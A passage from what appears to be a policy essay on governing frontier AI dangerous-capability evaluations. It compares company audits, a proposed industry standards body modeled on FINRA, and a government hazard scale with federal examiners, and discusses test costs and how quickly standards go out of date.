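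The accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls work. Even a fully independent auditor could therefore confirm that staff had followed the company's rule for scoring hints and shortcuts without examining the most important decision, the choice of that rule. Desai recognizes that people who know how to audit a company's procedures may not know how to test a model, and that neither auditors nor model testers can assess everything. To check a verdict on a dangerous capability, auditors would need either a common rule or the authority to say that the company's own rule is inadequate.

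An industry body might write such a rule. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with other leading companies to create such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, and its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

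FINRA's rules are effective because most American brokers who deal with the public have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The comparison with FINRA leaves out these features. The three AI companies planned to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. If a large developer can stay out, the members will be under pressure to relax their rules to compete.

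A government could instead set the thresholds and check them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale, like those American agencies use for nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and review safeguards during development.

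This plan covers both the threshold and who applies it, and it avoids relying on company-paid auditors. Examiners who work inside a company for years can still grow too close to it, so they would need to rotate or have someone else review their decisions. The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the scale. They might meet that deadline for cyberattacks, but if Anterola and colleagues are right about the missing evidence on biological weapons, the agencies would have to publish a provisional level based largely on expert judgment.

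### Cost and the risk of standardizing too early

Common tests cost money, and Desai warns that small developers may be unable to afford an expensive audit. Shared tests for cyberattacks are fairly cheap to run. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. Building the network took months, which is a good reason for developers to share it. Studies of whether novices can follow a model's laboratory advice are harder to make cheap, because each needs new participants.

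Regulators could ask for a cheap screening test first and require expensive studies only for models that do well on it. Company size is a poor substitute for that test because a small company can also release a dangerous model, and the weights can spread as widely as a large company's.

The more serious objection is that a standard may become outdated or prove wrong after companies and regulators depend on it. Cyber tests have become outdated especially fast. Anterola and colleagues rejected one established set of hacking problems because leading models already solved about 93 percent of it, and within months the first level of their own floor no longer distinguished between the best models.

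Rules about scoring and records should last longer than thresholds tied to a particular test. For example, a requirement to report runs with hints separately would work equally well for the test networks Zero Energy and The Last Ones and for any network that replaces them. Regulators could standardize those rules now and give each numerical threshold an expiry date. The old threshold would stay in force until they adopted a new one, so that a delay would not leave developers without a limit.
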